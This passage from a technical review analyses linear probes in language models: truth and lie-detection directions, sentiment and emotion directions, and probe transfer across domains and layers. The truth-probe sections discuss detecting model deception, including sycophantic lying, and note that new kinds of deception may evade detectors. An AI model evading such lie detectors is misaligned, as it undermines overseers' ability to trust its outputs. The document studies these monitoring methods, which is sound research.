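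$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\delta$ the class difference and $w$ the discriminant probe. LEACE reads the probe's score for an example and subtracts the matching amount of the class difference.

The researchers erased one of the five kinds of truth at a time, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, but this result is little evidence about the model. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic regression probe refitted after LEACE has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure, whatever the data are.

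After the researchers erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed in others, depending on which kind was erased. Erasing one kind would have erased all five if they shared only a single direction, and would have left the other probes' transfer unchanged if they shared nothing. The researchers conclude that the kinds of truth have partly overlapping sets of directions.

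However, some of the failures may be side effects of the erasure, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the domain it was fitted on. Suppose the class difference in that domain is (2, 2), with so much noise on the second axis that the discriminant probe relies almost entirely on the first. In another domain, it is (2, 0). LEACE subtracts about (2, 2) from this difference and leaves about (0, −2), a reversed truth signal on an axis that had none. A new probe could learn this signal and then fail to transfer.

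The researchers also fitted a model that divides the total "capacity" for truth among all possible groups of domains. It assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. But the model penalises capacity and requires it only for directions that the single-domain probes use, so it would assign none to a general direction that none of those probes use, even if one exists.

### The case for separate directions

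Azizian and colleagues had already trained a probe on six of their seven question-answering tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they held out, AUROC was well below the native probe's. A more flexible classifier, made of 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them, did no better on the held-out task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

They then asked whether the six other probes could be combined to recover the target direction:

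$$\theta = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_6\theta_6$$

The directions $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$ came from the other tasks, and only the six multipliers and the threshold were fitted to the target labels. The resulting probe was still less accurate than the native probe, so part of the native direction lies outside the span of the other six.

Finally, Azizian and colleagues compared a joint probe for all seven tasks with the sum of seven separately trained probes. The two performed about equally well, slightly below the native probes. They take this as confirmation that the directions are nearly perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with each other when added.

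Probes that overlap because they share a direction do not interfere when added. The sum of seven identical probes, for example, has the same direction and a greater length. If the earlier example is extended to seven domains, each with the shared axis and an axis of its own, the joint discriminant probe points in exactly the same direction as the sum of the separate probes. The best combination of six probes scores 0.81 in the seventh domain, compared with 1.00 for the native probe. Both results occur even though the domains share an axis, so the sum and span tests can show only that each task has something of its own, not that the tasks share nothing.

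### How a joint probe can work with nothing shared

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* could work even if the domains had no truth direction in common. Suppose each of seven domains has its own truth axis, perpendicular to the others. In each domain, the true and false classes are 2 apart along that domain's axis, with a spread of 1, and the other six axes carry no information about truth. A probe trained on one domain then scores 0.50 in any other.

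Now add the seven probes together to get (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). In each domain, one of the seven weights picks up the truth signal and the other six pick up noise. If the other axes have a spread of only 0.1, as when a feature of arithmetic problems hardly varies among trivia questions, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$s = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 + 6 \times 0.01}} = 1.94$$

and the AUROC is 0.92, the same as for the native probe. If the other axes have a spread of 1, $s$ is $2/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.76, and the AUROC is 0.70. A probe trained on six of the domains has no useful weight for the seventh and scores 0.50 there in both cases.

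| AUROC | Nothing shared, spread of 0.1 on other axes | Nothing shared, spread of 1 on other axes | One shared axis, one axis per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native probe | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| One domain to another | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Joint probe for all seven | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Six domains to the seventh | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The example generalizes to any set of domains in which no domain's class difference is a linear combination of the others. Some direction then gives true statements a higher average score than false ones in every domain. Ten domains will almost always meet this condition in a space of 8,192 dimensions. How well such a direction separates the classes depends on the noise, but its existence is almost no evidence about how the model represents truth.

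The expectation-inverted dataset gives a further reason for doubt. Its labels are reversed, so a joint probe that does well on both this dataset and the ordinary ones cannot be detecting literal truth. It may detect whether a statement is what the user expects, or it may be the sum of one direction that works under ordinary prompts and another that works under the dishonest prompt.

Stratified INLP rules out the simplest version of the example, in which each domain has its own signal on a single axis. Removing (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) forces the weights of any remaining direction on the seven axes to add up to zero, so no second joint probe can have a positive weight for every domain. Yet the researchers found five joint directions that worked in every domain. Five such directions could still exist with nothing shared if each domain had copies of its own signal on five or more axes, and the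 LessWrong results suggest that such copies are common.

The result of the second stage is consistent with either account. In the example with a spread of 1 on every axis, removing the joint direction lowers the native AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90, so each domain would still appear to have its own truth direction. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues met the same problem. After they used LEACE to erase information about the presence of a chest tube across all patients, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

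### Leaving one domain out

Only the bottom row of the table separates the first two columns from the third. The test in that row is called leave-one-domain-out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies it to classifiers of malicious prompts, treating each dataset as a domain: train on all the datasets except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. A joint probe can pass only if something it learned from the other domains also works in the new one.

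*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports no such test for its joint probe. The closest result is that probes trained on four kinds of truth did poorly on sycophantic lying in the chat models and somewhat better in the base models. The paper's list of training data suggests that the joint probe may not have been trained on the three older deception datasets. If so, they served as a partial held-out test, which the probe passed. But ordinary truth probes had already transferred to some of those datasets, and the joint probe was trained on both of the hard cases, sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

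Azizian and colleagues ran the test, but a transferred probe can score below the native probe and still beat chance. In the third column of the table, AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.81 even though a shared direction exists. Another of their experiments suggests that some information transfers. On held-out tasks, probes with their original thresholds accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on average. With no shared information, the two rates should be about equal. The 18-point gap corresponds to an average AUROC of roughly 0.6.

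Liu and colleagues ran a larger version with Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Their probes read the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers at once, so the boundary they found is not a direction in the residual stream of a single layer.

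| Training data | Average accuracy, logistic regression |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA alone | 54% |
| 14 other kinds of task | 69% |
| The same, plus other datasets for the target task | 71% |
| The same, plus the target dataset | 79% |

An accuracy of 69% on new kinds of task is well above chance, and it generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, and 10 per dataset worked about as well as 800. This transfer to new tasks is better evidence for a shared direction than the accuracy of a joint probe trained on every domain.

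The gap between 69% and 79% may overstate how much truth information is specific to a dataset. More than half of the gap came from the two summarisation datasets. Accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on one of them, but only from 71% to 75% on TriviaQA. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many text-generation datasets, so a probe trained on the target dataset could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. The same cue could also help a probe on held-out datasets with machine-written answers. GPT-4's style is less likely to explain the results on the multiple-choice datasets, where the wrong answers came with the questions.

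Passing a leave-one-out test therefore shows that the domains share something, but it need not be truth. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained for six different concepts in Qwen3-235B were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.05. But the six class differences shared one dominant direction, which the researchers interpret as a signal that someone had modified the prompt. If truth datasets shared a feature of this kind, a probe for it would pass the test.

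Failed transfer does not rule out a shared truth direction, because the training domains may all contain stronger signals that the probe learns instead. The result also depends on which domains stay in the training set. Leaving out TriviaQA but keeping Natural Questions, for instance, mostly tests whether the two trivia datasets resemble each other. Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving out whole kinds of task.

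### Steering along general and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compared how the two types of direction affect a model's answers. For 1,024 factual questions, the researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction from Stratified INLP to the activations of Llama 8B at layer 15 and measured how the difference in log-probability between the two answers changed.

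The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5% and 7% if the logarithms are natural. Both were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11 for the tenth of questions on which it was most confident. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it had a larger effect on the wrong answer.

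The researchers suggest that general directions may be superpositions, or sums, of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific parts influence what the model writes. In the seven-domain example, steering along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) moves the activations along each domain's axis by only 38% of the push's total length, and the rest goes into the other domains' axes. Movement along some of those axes may do harm on factual questions. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more than the general direction did, so a sum that included it could have a negative effect even if the sum's factual parts helped.

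The steering result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a truly general direction that the model doesn't use when it answers factual questions. The difference matters for lie detection because a general direction might detect a new kind of lie, whereas a sum of specific directions would detect only the kinds in its training data. The researchers warn that new kinds of deception may evade even detectors trained on many domains.

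## Sentiment probes tested on other datasets and token positions

As with truth, a direction that detects sentiment in many kinds of text could be one shared feature or a mixture of narrower ones. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted a sentiment direction to a few dozen adjectives, then tested it on other words, real film reviews and punctuation marks. They could not tell whether it was universal or only the main component of several task-specific directions.

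### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues wrote toy film reviews from a template with blanks for an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or "horrible" and "hated". They took the activations at the adjective and fitted a direction in five ways. Logistic regression and the difference between the class means use the sentiment labels. Two other methods ignore the labels. One takes the first principal component, and the other uses k-means clustering to split the activations into two groups and takes the line between their centres. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the model's output. It adjusts a direction until swapping the activations along it, between a positive and a negative review, changes the model's next-word prediction as much as possible.

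The cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that all five approximate a single direction. But all five were derived from the same adjectives, so the cosines show only that the methods agree on one dataset.

| Method | Cosine with logistic regression | Correct on web text | Shift, toy reviews | Shift, real reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
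|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 89% | 71% | 31% | 17% |
| Class difference | 0.99 | 80% | 74% | 28% | 17% |
| First principal component | 0.90 | 81% | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 110% | 47% | 54% |
| K-means | 0.79 | 78% | 67% | 22% | 15% |

For the web-text column, the researchers had GPT-4 judge whether the highest-scoring 0.1% and lowest-scoring 0.1% of tokens were positive or negative. The class difference and the logistic regression direction are only 8 degrees apart, yet one was right 80% of the time and the other 89%. A small difference in direction can matter this much if it lies along a noisy axis, and this test is especially sensitive to noise because a token can reach the top 0.1% for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The nine-point gap could also be due to chance, as it would be less than two standard errors with 100 tokens per direction.

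### From toy reviews to real ones

The last three columns show the direction's effect on the output of a different model, Pythia-1.4B. The researchers ran the model on one text, replaced the part of its activations along the direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment, and measured how far its output shifted from words of one sentiment toward words of the other. A shift of 100% is a complete reversal. The real reviews were 460 pairs of phrases that the model already classified correctly, taken from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

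DAS flipped the model's answer on 54% of the pairs and the first principal component on 12%, although the two directions have similar cosines with the logistic regression direction. This only suggests that such close directions can have different effects, because the cosines come from GPT-2. DAS was also the only method designed to change the output.

Measured by the size of the shift, DAS and logistic regression transferred equally well. Both kept 43% of their effect when moved from toy to real reviews, while the other three methods kept between 28% and 37%. DAS had a larger effect to begin with. The share of flipped answers exaggerates its lead, because an answer flips only when the shift passes about halfway.

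It is hard to tell how much of the lost effect comes from a change of direction, because the paired phrases have the same number of tokens but may have their emotional words in different places. A swap can therefore put the sentiment of one word onto an unrelated one. A direction fitted to the Treebank would have the same problem, so it would make a fair comparison.

Marks and Tegmark found that, for truth, the difference between class means changed a model's answers far more than the logistic regression direction did. For sentiment, the two directions were about equally effective, possibly because they were nearly the same, at least in GPT-2. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on its weights gives almost exactly the direction of the difference between class means.

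Tigges and colleagues also tested the k-means clusters on other kinds of word. In GPT-2 small, clusters fitted to adjectives classified verbs almost perfectly in most layers. Adverbs, tested in sentences about a traveller who walked somewhere cheerfully or gloomily, were harder to classify. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy on adverbs was about 50% in the early layers, 95% at layer 11 and 66% at layer 12. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 38 sentences, but such large changes are unlikely to be noise. They may still be due to the threshold rather than the direction. K-means puts each word in the group with the nearer centre, so if all the adverbs' activations shift the same way, they can all end up in one group even though the direction still ranks them correctly.

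Negation affects sentiment and truth similarly. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" has a negative sentiment score in the first layers of GPT-2 small and a positive one in later layers. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements likewise reversed on negated statements in early layers and recovered in the middle layers. In both cases, the early activations seem to reflect the words themselves and the later ones the meaning of the phrase.

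### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues found that a model stores sentiment at emotional words and also collects it at tokens with no emotional meaning of their own, a pattern they call the "summarization motif". In the toy reviews, GPT-2 small copies sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second occurrence of "movie". Later attention heads read it from there, so the model doesn't always have to look back at the emotional words.

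They studied this in more detail with Pythia-2.8B and short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. At the end of each story, the model has to say how one of them feels about an invitation. Some attention heads copy sentiment from the comma after "John hates parties" to the later mention of John's name, where other heads read it.

To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers replaced activations in the story with those from a version with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead. Replacing the phrases but not their commas reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 38%. Replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%.

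Punctuation mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each preference. In a version where each preference ended with a full stop, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, and to 1.15 with 22 tokens.

The next test used Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so this is a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and about half of the loss from removing it at every token.

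A finer measure is the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative". Removing the direction everywhere reduced this difference by 71%, while removing it at commas alone reduced it by 18%, only about a quarter as much. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%, so the drop isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

### Moving a probe from words to punctuation

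These results give some reason to expect that a probe trained on emotional words will also work at commas. Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation, which removed everything specific to that comma. Accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 when they removed only the sentiment direction. So the direction they derived from adjectives seems to carry nearly all the information at commas that the model uses for this task.

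They did not test how well a probe detects sentiment at commas. That would require applying the adjective probe to comma activations, measuring its AUROC, and comparing it with that of a probe trained at commas. The cosine between the two probes is also unknown. The direction's effect on the output makes an AUROC above chance likely, but it does not determine how far above chance the AUROC would be or what threshold to use. The threshold would probably need refitting.

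Labels also complicate the comparison, because a probe trained on adjectives learns the sentiment of words, whereas a comma may hold the sentiment of the clause before it. In "not bad," the word "bad" is negative but the clause is positive, so the probe could appear reversed at the comma even if the model used the same direction at both positions. A fair test would label each comma by its clause and report negated clauses separately.

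The choice of token position matters even for probes trained and tested in the same setting. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that the last token is not consistently the most informative one for sentiment. A probe may therefore score poorly at the last token because the sentiment is stored at an earlier one, even if the direction is unchanged.

### Hymns, newspapers and Facebook posts

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, produced a full transfer matrix for three collections of text. The first contains Danish hymns and fairy tales and English prose and poetry, from 1798 to 1965. The second, EmoBank, includes letters, blogs and newspaper articles, and the third consists of Facebook posts. For each collection, they computed the class difference between clearly positive and clearly negative sentences. They then scored every sentence along it and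 measured the rank correlation with human ratings:

| Direction from | Tested on literature | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EmoBank | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The transferred directions kept 94% to 98% of the native correlation. The largest loss for a single genre was on EmoBank's essays, where the Facebook direction scored 0.55 and EmoBank's own direction scored 0.63. On the Danish hymns, the Facebook direction scored 0.62 and the literature direction scored 0.67. The native scores were computed on data that included the sentences used for fitting, but cross-validation gave nearly the same values.

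Lyngbaek and colleagues found stable transfer across genre, period and language, but they used a kind of model that favours it. Their multilingual sentence-embedding model produces one vector per sentence and is trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The residual stream of a chat model may not be as consistent. Their results also can't be compared directly with those for truth probes, because they are correlations with a continuous rating, while the truth-probe results are AUROCs for two classes.

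The neutral sentences in this study lay to one side of the line between the negative and positive averages, which gives the data the banana shape of the title. A probe trained on negative and neutral sentences will therefore point in a somewhat different direction from one trained on neutral and positive sentences. Two probes could have a lower cosine simply because the boundary between the classes falls in a different place in each dataset.

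*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred a sentiment probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. The researchers trained the probe on Treebank sentences in the smaller model and aligned the two models using 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.875 in the larger model, compared with 0.885 for the native probe. The probe direction has to change because the two models' activations have different widths, but a linear map preserves almost all of the probe's performance.

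Ying and colleagues found almost no relation between plain cosine and transfer ($R^2$ = 0.06) across eight general text-classification datasets, but this is weaker evidence about sentiment than it may seem. Only two of the datasets, film reviews from IMDB and product reviews from Amazon, are about sentiment, so only two of the 56 ways to train on one dataset and test on another go from sentiment to sentiment. Most of the others pair unrelated tasks, such as recognising a news topic and answering a yes-or-no question. The low $R^2$ is therefore a reason for caution when comparing probes for different concepts, and sentiment probes could have a high cosine and transfer well without changing it much.

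### Emotion directions and sentiment

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions also capture sentiment. They averaged the activations of two small Qwen models over texts labelled with one of eight emotions. They then subtracted the average for the four negative emotions from the average for the four positive ones to get a valence direction, and compared it with the class difference between positive and negative tweets.

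In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two was only 0.08. More than 99% of the variation among neutral texts lay along a single principal component. After Khan and colleagues removed that component from the emotion directions, the cosine rose to 0.72. But the accuracy of a sentiment probe that used the eight emotion scores fell only slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0%.

The cosine and accuracy figures describe different directions, so this may not be another case where the two measures disagree. Khan and colleagues trained the probe on sentiment labels, so its weights on the eight scores could cancel the unwanted component. The valence direction has fixed weights, so it cannot adjust for that component. When each emotion direction was used to detect its own emotion without reweighting, removing the component raised the average AUROC across all layers from 0.62 to 0.88. The low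 cosine may therefore have correctly indicated that the original valence direction would make a poor probe.

The cosine also indicated how well a direction steered the model. Shifting the activations by 5% of their length along the original valence direction changed the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" by 0.11 on tweets, less than the best of 50 random directions (0.19). The cleaned direction changed it by 0.39, almost as much as the sentiment direction (0.40).

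Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers that combined the emotion scores with the model's own answer, then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. In the smaller model, adding emotion scores to a classifier trained on tweets removed 44% of its errors on other tweets but only 7% of its errors on Amazon reviews. For a classifier trained on film reviews, the gain was small but did not shrink on the new dataset: it was 1.0 percentage point on film reviews and 1.6 on Amazon reviews. In the larger model, adding emotion scores made no clear difference on Amazon reviews for the classifier trained on film reviews, and slightly lowered accuracy for the one trained on tweets. Because the classifiers also used the model's answer, these results measure the practical value of the emotion scores more than the stability of their directions.

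### Emotion without emotion words

A probe trained on sentences like "I was devastated" may learn to detect the word "devastated" instead of the emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 80 texts that name an emotion and 96 short scenes that convey one without any emotion words, such as a table set for two beside an urn. He trained probes to distinguish eight emotions in one set and tested them on the other. The table gives the AUROC in each direction, along with the share of the native probe's above-chance performance that the transferred probe kept ($\rho$):

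| Model | Named to unnamed | $\rho$ | Unnamed to named | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, chat | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Llama 1B, base | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B, base | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 9B, chat | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on the scenes transferred better in all six models. Keeman concludes that these probes learn a purer emotion signal, while probes trained on named emotions partly rely on the emotion words. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion. In the other four, much of the difference arises because the texts with emotion words are easier to classify, and the values of $\rho$ differ by only 0.01 to 0.05.

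The position of the probe may have made transfer easier. Keeman prompted the model to name the emotion and took the activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model named it. A probe there could detect the word the model is about to write, which would be the same whether or not the text names the grief. Probing the last word of each text, without a question after it, would show whether the model represents the emotion in the same way before it has to answer.

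In the Gemma chat model, the probes transferred between the two sets with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96, but cosines between the activations themselves would not have shown that the sets share a code for emotion. Texts from the two sets had an average cosine of 0.956 when they shared an emotion and 0.958 when they did not. Most of each activation vector is probably common to all the texts, so a difference between emotions that is large enough for a probe to detect barely affects the cosine.

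## Probes moved from one layer to another

A probe trained on one layer can be tested on another using the same text, labels and token position. Any loss in accuracy must then come from what the model computes between the two layers.

### What later layers do to a direction

Layer $k$ takes the activation $h_k$ and adds its own output to it, so that $h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)$. Leaving out the threshold, a probe trained at layer $l$ and moved to a later layer $m$ computes

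$$w \cdot h_m = w \cdot h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} w \cdot F_k(h_k)$$

A probe's score at a later layer is its score at the original layer plus whatever the layers in between write along $w$, so only those additions can make transfer worse. If they are the same for every text, only the threshold is wrong. If they differ between the two classes, the gap between the classes widens, closes or reverses. Any other variation from text to text adds noise. Transfer should therefore be good between nearby layers and usually get worse with distance.

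Later layers can also add information about the concept along new directions. This rotates the class difference, and usually the probe trained at the later layer, but it doesn't make the old probe less accurate unless the layers also write along the old probe's direction $w$. A probe can therefore transfer well even when the cosine between the two layers' concept directions is low.

Activations also grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which every layer adds a random vector of length 1. After $L$ layers the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer has to add a vector of about that length to overwrite it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the residual stream grows faster when layers add vectors that point partly in its current direction.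 Most transformers normalise each layer's input but not its output, and according to *Peri-LN* (2025), the variance of their activations grows linearly with depth before training and can grow exponentially with depth after training.

An increase in activation size alone can make a probe's threshold fail without changing its AUROC. If the probe's weighted sums average 4 for negative examples and 6 for positive ones, a threshold of 5 lies between the two averages. Doubling the activations moves the averages to 8 and 12, both above the threshold.

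The growth lowers the AUROC only if it adds noise along the probe direction, and it may add little along any single direction. In a stream with 5,376 dimensions, random noise with a total length of 100 adds a spread of only about 1.4 along any one direction. Noise concentrated in a few dimensions can lower the AUROC far more if the probe puts weight on them.

### Moving forward and moving backward

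A probe moved back to an earlier layer may rely on directions where the model has not yet written anything about the concept. Suppose the class difference is (2, 0) at an early layer, and later layers add a difference of 4 along the second axis, making it (2, 4). The early probe, (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.92 at its own layer, and the late probe has an AUROC of almost 1 at its own. The table shows how each probe performs at the other layer, depending on the noise.

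| Noise | Plain cosine | Early probe at late layer | Late probe at early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on both axes at both layers | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Same, but 0.01 on the second axis at the early layer | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Same as the row above, but 3 on the first axis at the late layer | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

In the first row, most of the late probe's weight is on an axis that carries only noise at the early layer. In the second, that axis carries almost nothing at the early layer, so the weight on it doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy. In the third, later layers have added noise to the original signal, so the early probe fails at the late layer. Addition therefore gives a reason to expect accuracy to depend on the direction of transfer, but not to expect the same direction always to do better.

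### The tuned lens and its transfer penalty

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of transfer for a readout of the next word instead of a single concept. It started from the logit lens, which applies a model's final output stage to the activations of an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. This is itself a transfer test, from the last layer to earlier ones. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, for example, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just read.

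The tuned lens applies a translator, $A_l h + b_l$, to each layer's output before the output stage. The constant $b_l$ corrects for the average of what later layers would have added, and the matrix $A_l$ corrects for changes in direction and scale. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators to match the model's final predictions. Each translator is the kind of explicit map between layers that Yao, Li and Liu asked for.

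Belrose and colleagues then applied the translator from each layer of Pythia 12B at the other layers. They defined the transfer penalty as the translator's loss at the new layer minus its loss at the layer it was trained on. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. They were also lower where the two layers' activations had similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78), as one would expect if transfer depends on how noise is distributed. The covariance changed smoothly with depth after the researchers excluded two dimensions with extreme variance, which appear around layer 4.

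Penalties were higher for translators trained on layers with the two extreme dimensions and tested on layers without them than for the reverse. The extreme dimensions may be the cause, but the definition of the penalty would produce some asymmetry anyway, because it subtracts the loss at the training layer instead of the native loss at the target layer. Native loss is lower at later layers. Suppose it is 4 at an early layer and 3 at a late one, and a transferred translator has a loss 0.5 higher than the native one in either direction. The penalty is then 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 for moving from the early layer to the late one, and 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 for moving from the late layer to the early one.

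Raw accuracy has a similar bias. A 2024 cross-layer study found that accuracy declined smoothly with the distance between layers and that probes did better on deeper layers than on earlier ones. But accuracy also rose with depth in general, which may partly explain the second result.

### Two maps for a preference probe

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about transfer between personas, but an appendix contains the clearest published pair of maps, one for cosine and one for transfer. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one it carried out. They computed a preference score for each task from these choices, then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict the score from the activations. They tested every probe at every layer on unseen tasks,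 measuring the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

Native probes already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2. The correlation was highest in layers 26 to 35, where it peaked at about 0.83, and then declined slowly through layer 59.

| Layers compared | Plain cosine | Transferred predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours within 29–59 | at least 0.8 | close to native |
| Any two within 29–59 | at least 0.5 | close to native |
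| One within 2–17, one within 29–59 | near 0 | poor in both directions |

The two tests clearly disagree in the middle row. For a least-squares probe, the transferred correlation equals the native correlation multiplied by the correlation between the two probes' predictions, by the same algebra as in the Mahalanobis theorem. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the predictions would equal the cosine between the probes, and a native value of 0.82 would fall to 0.41. Since the transferred values stayed close to the native ones, the two probes must give nearly the same predictions despite the angle between them. They differ mostly in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

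Some of the agreement within the late block may arise because all the probes were trained on the same tasks. The residual stream carries each task's peculiarities from one layer to the next, so probes at neighbouring layers can learn the same ones. Training the two probes on separate halves of the tasks would remove this effect from the cosines. The effect matters less for the transfer scores because those come from new tasks.

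Gilg and colleagues conclude that one preference direction persists, largely unchanged, through most of the model. This is a generous reading, because the stable block covers only a little over half of the layers even when counted from layer 26, where they see the direction settle. The early probes may also be detecting something other than preference. At layer 2 the model has done very little computation, and a correlation of 0.6 could come from the task's vocabulary, since harmful requests and maths problems differ from the first layer on. The low cosine between early and late probes would then reflect two different signals rather than one concept that has changed direction. Testing the early probes on topics left out of training would help to distinguish these two explanations.

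Gilg and colleagues made the cosine map at both the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and the role-marker after it, which names the assistant as the next speaker. Both maps had the same early and late families, and the native probes were almost equally good at the two positions in the best layers, so the choice of position hardly affects how stable the direction looks across layers. But each map compares probes from only one position, so the maps do not show whether a probe trained on the role-marker would work at the end-of-turn token. It probably would, because the two tokens are so close together. Averaging over the words of the task gave visibly weaker probes than either position.

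### Readable after the model has stopped using it

The stable block does not match the layers where the direction affects what the model does. Gilg and colleagues steered by adding each layer's own probe direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. This had a large effect on the choice only between layers 17 and 26, and the effect was largest at layer 23. Most of that range lies in the gap between the two families.

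A second intervention worked at somewhat later layers. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn activation from one run into the other. Copying it at a single layer almost never flipped the choice at layers up to 24, flipped it more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, and almost never flipped it at layer 35. By then the rest of the model seems to have already retrieved the choice from that token.

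Probes can still read preference at that token as far as layer 59, and transfer stays good throughout. This fits the view of the residual stream as a sum, in which information stays until some layer removes it, whether or not anything still uses it. Good transfer across the last 25 layers of this range may therefore be better evidence that nothing overwrote the information than that the direction continues to play a role.

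### The same layer, several passes later

Comparing layers usually means comparing different sets of weights. Looped models avoid this because they run the same layers several times for each token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times. Layer 16 on the first loop and layer 16 on the fourth are 144 layer updates apart but have the same weights, so a probe can be moved between them without a change of weights. The model also normalises its activations at the end of every loop, which limits how large they grow.

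Kirin's probe ranks candidate answers to a question by quality. It scores the difference between two answers' activations, so any shift that affects both equally cancels out, and it uses no threshold that could be miscalibrated. The measure is how often the top-ranked answer is among the best, and chance is 0.28. Native probes scored 0.40 to 0.43 on the first loop, depending on the layer, and about 0.2 higher on the fourth.

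Probes from the second and third loops came within 0.02 of native probes on the fourth loop, but probes from the first loop did 0.11 to 0.21 worse there. When Kirin moved the fourth-loop probe back to the first loop, it did about as well as the native probe at layers 16 and 24, and 0.045 worse at layer 8. The first loop therefore may not store answer quality in a different form, as the first-loop probes' results alone would suggest.

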